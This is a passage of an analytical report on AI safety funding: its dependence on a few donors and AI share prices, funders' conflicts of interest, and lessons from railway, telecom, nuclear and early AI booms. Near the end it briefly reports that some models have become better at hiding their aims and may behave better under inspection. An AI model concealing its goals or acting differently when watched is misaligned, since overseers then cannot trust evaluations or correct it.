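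The field depends heavily on one couple. Coefficient, which they fund, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides the other $34 million. That is about as much as the fund recommended in all of 2025, so almost all of the fund's growth came from Moskovitz.

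Coefficient's spending rose alongside technology shares, but wealth is only part of the explanation. Its staff now expect powerful AI sooner and have found more projects worth funding. They also expect other donors to arrive, and because organizations take time to hire, Coefficient wants them to be large enough to use the new money well when it comes. Safety spending can therefore rise before these donors have turned their wealth into cash. If AI shares fell before the donors could sell, organizations that had expanded might be unable to fund their next stage, which is the same financing risk that startups face.

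### Giving from AI shares

In late 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth $130 billion. The foundation's predecessor granted only $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. In 2025 the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits for work such as job training and mental health support, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). In 2026 OpenAI announced that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The money covers medicine, jobs and community programs as well as AI resilience, a category that includes model safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. In June the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million of resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them, according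 to Manifund.

The OpenAI Foundation could keep spending $1 billion a year even if OpenAI lost half its value, because that is less than 1% of the foundation's $130 billion stake. But it would need cash to do so. Much of its wealth exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out, and OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which would put the combined pledge at about $21 billion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the pledge was worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's public share sale in November. Its value rose about fivefold in ten months and could also fall quickly. Anthropic plans to put another 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that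 price, into a public benefit fund. It also matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares in an offer that began in February, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, but many can't sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Spending 10% a year would release $37 billion, or nearly $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. Most of it may go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health or animal welfare. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models how much could reach AI safety, given what donors can sell, how fast they give and which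 causes they choose. If 3% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, that would add $1.1 billion a year, over half the 2026 total. Announcements also don't always become grants. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems never to have arrived.

The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI would shrink just as the need for checks grew. That is plausible if a slump leads struggling labs to cut their own testing, but a slump would probably also slow work on new models. Funding that rises with AI shares is most plentiful when labs are growing fastest, which may be when outside scrutiny is most useful. The harder problem is that research takes years and is difficult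 to sustain on a budget that swings every year.

A boom also makes safety research more expensive. Some people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In a boom, safety budgets may therefore grow faster than the amount of research they fund.

### Government money

Governments set budgets in advance, so a fall in technology shares doesn't immediately reduce their research grants. Elections and deficits can reduce them, and higher interest rates increase the interest on government debt, which leaves less for other spending. Government programs are also small. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities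 about $1.5 million per award for a year's work.

Public programs are partly exposed to the AI boom. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the contributors to the Alignment Project. Berger told Smith that government AI institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have had trouble keeping staff, and high salaries at the labs are one likely reason. Berger sees philanthropy as a way to build expertise until governments are ready to regulate, partly because regulators could later hire the people it trains.

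### Funders who own AI shares

A funder with shares in an AI company gains from research that helps the company and may lose from research that leads to stricter rules. It could influence the field without interfering in anyone's results, for example by funding work that makes models more reliable, and so easier to sell, while turning down proposals to limit training. Researchers might also avoid criticizing a company whose shares fund their salaries, especially when one funder provides half the field's money.

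Owners who pledge their shares to charity give up the personal profit, but the charity's budget still depends on the share price. If a three-month pause cost Anthropic 12.5% of its value, as in the earlier example of a lab pausing alone, the founders' pledge would shrink by $14 billion. OpenAI describes the same link as an advantage, because its foundation will have more to give if the company succeeds. Critics doubt that the foundation can be independent. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a nonprofit coalition that follows OpenAI, asked whether it was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk," according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

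Some funders have tried to cut their financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, Pollard reports, but they have not named the nonprofit. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it would donate its shares in the AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so any rise in their value would pay for bed nets rather than for Coefficient's work on AI policy. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, which protects its independence but rules out many of the richest potential donors.

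Some evidence suggests that owning AI shares doesn't stop funders from supporting work that could hurt the companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, yet his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits, off-switches and liability laws for AI. The Center for AI Safety took FTX's money while FTX was a major Anthropic shareholder, and in 2026 it organized the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. The second case is weak evidence because FTX had sold its shares two years before the statement and could no longer reward or punish anyone.

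Published grants can't show whether owning AI shares affects a funder's choices, because they leave out the proposals the funder rejected. A better test would compare how funders with and without AI shares judge the same applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had two funders, but both had invested in Anthropic. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026, lets a larger group of funders choose from one pool of applications, so it could allow the comparison if it published each funder's choices.

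## What earlier investment booms show about speed and safety

AI labs and the outside researchers who check them both depend on the AI boom, so both would lose money in a crash. Four earlier episodes suggest what might follow: the British railway boom of the 1840s, the US telecom boom of the late 1990s, the US rush to build nuclear reactors, and the loss of AI research funding in the 1970s and 1980s. The high cost of capital played some part in the first three, but disappointing demand mattered at least as much. The busts reduced how much companies built, but none clearly made the technology safer. The main safety rules followed accidents, in one case more than forty years after the crash.

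### The size of the AI boom

The table compares spending in each boom with GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year.

| Boom | Year | Share of GDP | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | about 7% | All railway investment |
| US telecom | 2000 | 1.2% | Capital expenditure of listed telecom companies |
| US nuclear power | 1970–80 | under 1% | All plant spending by investor-owned utilities, nuclear or not |
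| Early US AI research | 1988 | 0.005% | Federal funding only |
| AI, by company accounts | 2026 | 2.4% | Worldwide capital expenditure of five hyperscalers (forecast) |
| AI, by national statistics | Early 2026 | 0.8% | AI data centers, computers and networks in the United States |

The two AI figures differ because they cover different spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up forecasts for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, including warehouses and foreign data centers. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counts only American investment in AI, for the first quarter of the year. That analysis, published by Epoch AI, includes spending on computers only where it exceeds the earlier trend.

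Company accounts are the better basis for comparing AI with telecom because they exist for both booms. Listed telecom companies raised their capital expenditure from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or from 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure was 0.6% of GDP in 2022 and is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026. That increase of about 1.8 points would be three times the telecom increase, over four years instead of five. Wachter and Wachter put the telecom peak higher, at about 1.5%, which would make AI's increase roughly twice as large.

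Other definitions narrow the gap. Advisor Perspectives (2025) pointed out that the 1990s boom looks much bigger if it includes the computers and software that other businesses bought. But AI spending has roughly doubled since that comparison. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, Slok (2026) reports that analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend about 3% of GDP in every year from 2027 to 2029. Slok works for Apollo, which has arranged loans for AI chips.

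The railway figure comes from FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. It is consistent with The Property Chronicle's estimate that investment was £44 million in 1847, when British GDP was at most about £600 million. Railway investment was therefore about three times as large a share of Britain's economy as AI investment is of America's.

The nuclear figure is an upper limit because only part of the spending it counts went to reactors. Investor-owned utilities spent $24.6 billion on all their plant in 1980, or 0.9% of GDP, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The figure for early AI leaves out private spending, but even if companies had spent ten times as much as the government, the total would have been about 0.06% of GDP.

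### British railways in the 1840s

Interest rates were low when the railway boom began in 1844. Government bonds paid about 3% a year and sound companies about 4%, according to *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). Investors hoped for 10% from railways. This hope had some basis, because people who had bought railway shares in the 1830s had done well.

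An investor could typically buy a £20 share with a £1 deposit, but owed the other £19 in installments, known as calls, as construction went ahead. Someone who put down £50 for 50 shares could have to find another £950. By October 1845 some shareholders were selling shares to meet their calls, which pushed prices down, according to the investment firm Winton (2018). The Bank of England raised its interest rate that month, but only from 2.5% to 3%. It tightened severely in 1847, after poor harvests forced Britain to pay for imported food with gold, and its rate reached 8% that October.

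Construction continued long after share prices turned.

| Year | Miles of new line opened |
|---|---|
| 1845 | 296 |
| 1846 | 606 |
| 1847 | 803 |
| 1848 | 1,182 |
| 1849 | 869 |
| 1850 | 625 |
| 1851 | 269 |

Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, spending in 1847 and openings in 1848. Part of the delay was the time it takes to build a railway. But companies could also legally require shareholders to pay further instalments on their shares, whatever the shares were worth. AI developers' long contracts for computing capacity could similarly keep construction going for a year or more after investors lose confidence. Tight money affected new projects sooner. Parliament approved almost no new lines in 1849, and companies built only about half of the 8,000 miles it had approved during the boom.

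The investment failed because railways cost more to build and run than their promoters had forecast and attracted less traffic, not because of interest rates. A mile of line cost about £35,000 and brought in £3,470 a year in 1845, or 9.9% of its cost. By 1850 it brought in £2,080, or 5.9%, before paying for staff and fuel. Dividends averaged about 2.8% over the following decade, less than the 3% investors could have earned from government bonds.

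Railway safety regulation began before the boom. An 1840 law let the government inspect new lines, and an 1842 law let it postpone opening any that an inspector thought dangerous. Inspectors could still miss a fault. In 1846 one approved a new bridge over the River Dee at Chester, which had long beams of cast iron, a material that can snap without warning. The bridge collapsed in May 1847, killing five people. The government then ordered a study of iron in railway structures, and engineers largely abandoned the design.

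The financial crash had no clear effect on safety. Inspectors had fewer new lines to check afterward, but they couldn't force companies to improve lines that were already open. Inspectors recommended better brakes and signals for decades, and many companies put off paying for them, probably in part because dividends were poor, though managers also disliked government interference. In June 1889, part of a crowded excursion train ran backward down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit another train, killing about 80 people. Within three months, Parliament had made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains, along with signaling that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track.

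Railway investors got protection sooner than passengers. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) traces the modern prospectus, which warns buyers of new shares about risks, to the railway manias. A prospectus covers harm to other people only where it might cost the company money. Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second document about their risks to the public. Chakravorti runs a register of such harms and so has an interest in the idea, but prospectuses do leave this gap.

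### US telecom networks, 1996–2002

In 1996, Congress opened local telephone markets to competition, and companies raced to lay fiber-optic cable. Treasury yields were above 5%, and the newer companies often paid around 10% on their bonds. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel also lent customers money to buy their products, much as chip and cloud companies now invest in AI developers.

The companies laying fiber overestimated demand. Executives and analysts often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was actually doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 2,000 and the second by eight. New equipment also let each fiber carry many more signals, so capacity grew faster than the amount of cable. In 2002, only 2.7% of the fiber was in use.

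Higher interest rates made borrowing harder, but they don't fully explain the telecom bust. The Fed raised its overnight rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000, then cut it to 1.75% by the end of 2001. Telecom investment kept falling anyway and had roughly halved by 2003. Lenders doubted that the networks would ever earn enough to repay their debts, and a lower overnight rate didn't change that. If lenders lost confidence in AI's future revenue, a rate cut might likewise do little to restart construction.

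Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest US bankruptcy. It had inflated its profits by billions of dollars by recording running costs as investments. This fits the model by Povel, Singh and Winton in which companies fake results late in a boom and investors find out in the bust.

Global Crossing's cable stayed in use after its original owners lost their investment. The company had listed about $22 billion of assets, but an investor from Singapore bought 61.5% of the reorganized company for $250 million, valuing it at about $400 million. To earn 12% a year, the new owners needed an annual profit of about $50 million, whereas a buyer who had paid $22 billion would have needed $2.6 billion. Network owners could therefore sell capacity cheaply, which helped broadband and online video to spread.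 According to *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note, the case for fiber turned out to be right, but the original investors had lost their money by then.

Telecom is a weak test of safety, because an idle cable endangers nobody. The closest equivalent is reliability, which the bust did some damage to. When the broadband company NorthPoint ran out of money in March 2001, it cut off about 100,000 lines with little notice, but WorldCom kept its network running under bankruptcy protection. Whether customers keep their service may therefore depend on whether a failing company can reorganize in an orderly way, and the same would apply to a bank or hospital that relied on a failing AI developer.

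Congress responded quickly to the fraud. Nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. As with the railways, the reform that followed most directly from the crash protected investors.

### US nuclear power

In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse offered to build reactors at a guaranteed price. According to AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, a rush of orders followed, and the two companies ended the offer after losing money on it. The risk then passed to utilities and their customers, but utilities kept ordering reactors.

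| Years | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972–74 | 107 | 14 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 |

The accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979, can't fully explain the collapse. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* sets out the usual account, in which new safety rules raised costs until reactors could no longer compete. But the table shows that orders had almost stopped four years before the accident, and that by the time it happened, utilities had already cancelled 52 of the 100 reactors they would abandon by the end of 1982.

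Utilities with an A credit rating paid 4.7% on new bonds in 1965, 9.2% in 1970, 10.3% in 1975 and 13.4% in 1980, according to the Energy Information Administration. In 1980 they earned only 11.5% on their shareholders' money, less than the interest on their new bonds. Their shares sold for about 70% of the recorded value of the assets behind them, so issuing more at that price hurt existing shareholders. These conditions gave managers a strong reason to build as little as possible.

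Demand had also fallen short. Before the 1973 oil embargo, utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more, enough to double within ten years. By 1982 they expected growth of 1.8% to 4.2%, depending on the region. They cited weaker demand for 52 of the 100 cancellations, trouble raising money for 44, and changing regulation for 38, often giving several reasons at once. Trouble raising money was the only reason given for five reactors, and regulation was never the only one. These are the utilities' own explanations, so they may understate bad planning.

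The Tennessee Valley Authority's choices help separate the effects of finance and demand on reactor cancellations. The federally owned utility could borrow and raise prices more easily than private companies, but it still cancelled four reactors in 1982 and gave weaker demand as the only reason. Finance probably mattered more for investor-owned utilities, which had about three-quarters of US generating capacity but made 88 of the 100 cancellations, although they may also have ordered more reactors for their size. Their shortage of money was partly a political choice, because state regulators set electricity prices and could have raised them.

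Financing and safety rules are hard to separate because each makes the other more expensive. Suppose a builder borrows $1 billion in equal yearly amounts for a reactor's wages and materials, and repays it with interest when the reactor is finished.

| Interest rate | Cost if built in 5 years | Cost if built in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.11 billion | $1.26 billion |
| 13% | $1.30 billion | $1.84 billion |

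The higher rate alone adds 17% to the cost and the longer schedule alone adds 14%, but together they add 67%. A safety rule that delays construction therefore adds much more to the cost when interest rates are high. Attributing the whole increase to either the rule or the interest rate would exaggerate that factor's effect.

Cost studies deal with part of this problem by estimating an overnight cost, meaning what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* separates this from costs that grow with time. Even before interest, the 75 US reactors that companies began building between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average. New safety requirements account for some of that increase, but so do poor management, low productivity and designs that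 changed during construction.

Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* describes a study of seven countries and attributes most of the growth in American nuclear costs to regulation after Three Mile Island. That is plausible for reactors that were half-built at the time of the accident in 1979, since their owners had to change them while borrowing at record rates. But it does little to explain why orders had stopped earlier. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, which covers the years up to 1976, already tracked rising costs, licensing delays and interest rates.

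Utilities' shareholders bore only part of the cost of cancelled plants. Under the most common arrangement, which let a utility recover its spending over ten years, the Energy Information Administration estimated that shareholders bore 28% of the cost, customers 30% and taxpayers 43% (figures are rounded). Managers who expected this had less reason to be careful about what they ordered. Broadcom's and Google's backstops for AI debt also shift losses away from the original lenders, but to other companies' shareholders rather than the public.

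Nuclear plants became safer after 1979, mostly because of the accident at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for ten months, then required better operator training, control room changes, and approved evacuation plans. Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and the industry's insurer considers its ratings when setting premiums. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s. The industry's poor finances don't seem to have prevented these improvements, and Hausman found that plants later sold to profit-seeking owners became safer, if anything.

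The cancellations improved safety in a narrower sense, since unfinished reactors can't melt down. But utilities replaced some of the lost electricity by burning coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. They cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel units in the years when they cancelled 100 reactors. Slowing one technology can therefore increase the harm from another. Similarly, if expensive capital stopped only the more careful AI developers, less careful ones could take their place and cause more harm.

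### The early collapses in AI funding

Interest rates had little to do with the first two slumps in AI research, because governments provided most of the money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, paid for most American AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s.

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the US Defense Department to funding research with a direct military use. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical review of AI for Britain's science research council, and British funding for the field fell sharply. An American panel raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA moved money out of robotics.

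Historians disagree about how badly AI research suffered in the 1970s. *AI winter*, an online history, describes 1974 to 1980 as a major slump, but Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. The National Research Council supports a middle position. DARPA's funding for its three main university centers did not fall much, but researchers had less freedom because the agency wanted more progress reports and practical results.

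A new boom began in 1983, when DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. Federal funding for AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Companies sold expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists, and Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs. Then cheaper workstations from Sun Microsystems replaced the Lisp machines, and customers found that a small change in the facts could make an expert system useless.

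*AI winter* dates the end of new Strategic Computing spending on AI to 1988, although total federal funding still rose that year. The timing of the downturn doesn't fit an explanation based on the cost of capital, because ten-year Treasury yields fell from an average of about 12% in 1984, as the boom gathered pace, to about 8% in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

Safety was hardly an issue, because these programs mostly gave advice and rarely acted on their own. One failure did improve testing. In the 1970s DARPA spent about $3 million a year for five years on speech recognition, then ended the program after a dispute over whether the best system had met its goal. Nobody had settled the details of the test in advance. When DARPA returned to the field in 1984, it first agreed on the tests with researchers. Today's labs have a similar problem when their safety policies depend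 on whether a model has crossed a vaguely defined threshold.

### Where the comparisons break down

Chips lose value much faster than cable or track. If chips lose 20% of their value a year and fiber loses 4%, then after five years $100 of chips is worth $33 and $100 of fiber is worth $82. A long slump in AI would therefore leave later developers much less cheap capacity than the telecom bust left broadband companies, although buildings and power connections would last. Progress could slow for longer as a result.

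In the first year or two of a slump, however, the chips would still be useful, and lenders who had seized them might rent them out at very low prices. Small developers that do little testing could then afford far more computing. Telecom's new owners also cut prices, but cheap bandwidth did not carry this kind of risk.

Today's largest builders are also much richer than the companies behind earlier booms. Railways depended on calls on shareholders for more money, and the new fiber companies depended on risky bonds. In June 2026 *The Capex Cycle* found that the AI build-out was funded mostly by operating cash flow (the cash a business generates before it pays for capital expenditure) and much less by debt. That advantage is shrinking as the hyperscalers' free cash flow falls, but Alphabet or Microsoft could still survive a crash that ruined a company like CoreWeave.

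A crash might leave a few rich companies in control of frontier AI. As in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a survivor with a large lead would have more time to test its models, but fewer rivals and customers would be able to question its decisions. Earlier busts offer little guidance, because regulators or courts oversaw the surviving railway, reactor and telecom companies, while AI developers face much weaker oversight.

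The largest difference is that no earlier boom produced something that might act against its makers. Anthropic has told investors that some of its models have become better at hiding their aims, so a model might behave better during an inspection, which a bridge cannot do. Railway and nuclear regulators also learned from accidents small enough to recover from. The collapse of the Dee bridge at Chester killed five people, and the Three Mile Island accident injured no one, according to the Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions*. If the first serious AI failure is similarly limited, it may lead to better rules, as those accidents did. A disaster that spread before anyone could contain it would leave much less chance to learn.

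The danger from existing AI systems would also remain after a bust. A reactor that is never finished can't melt down, but a bankrupt lab's finished models could keep running, and its creditors could sell copies to the highest bidder.
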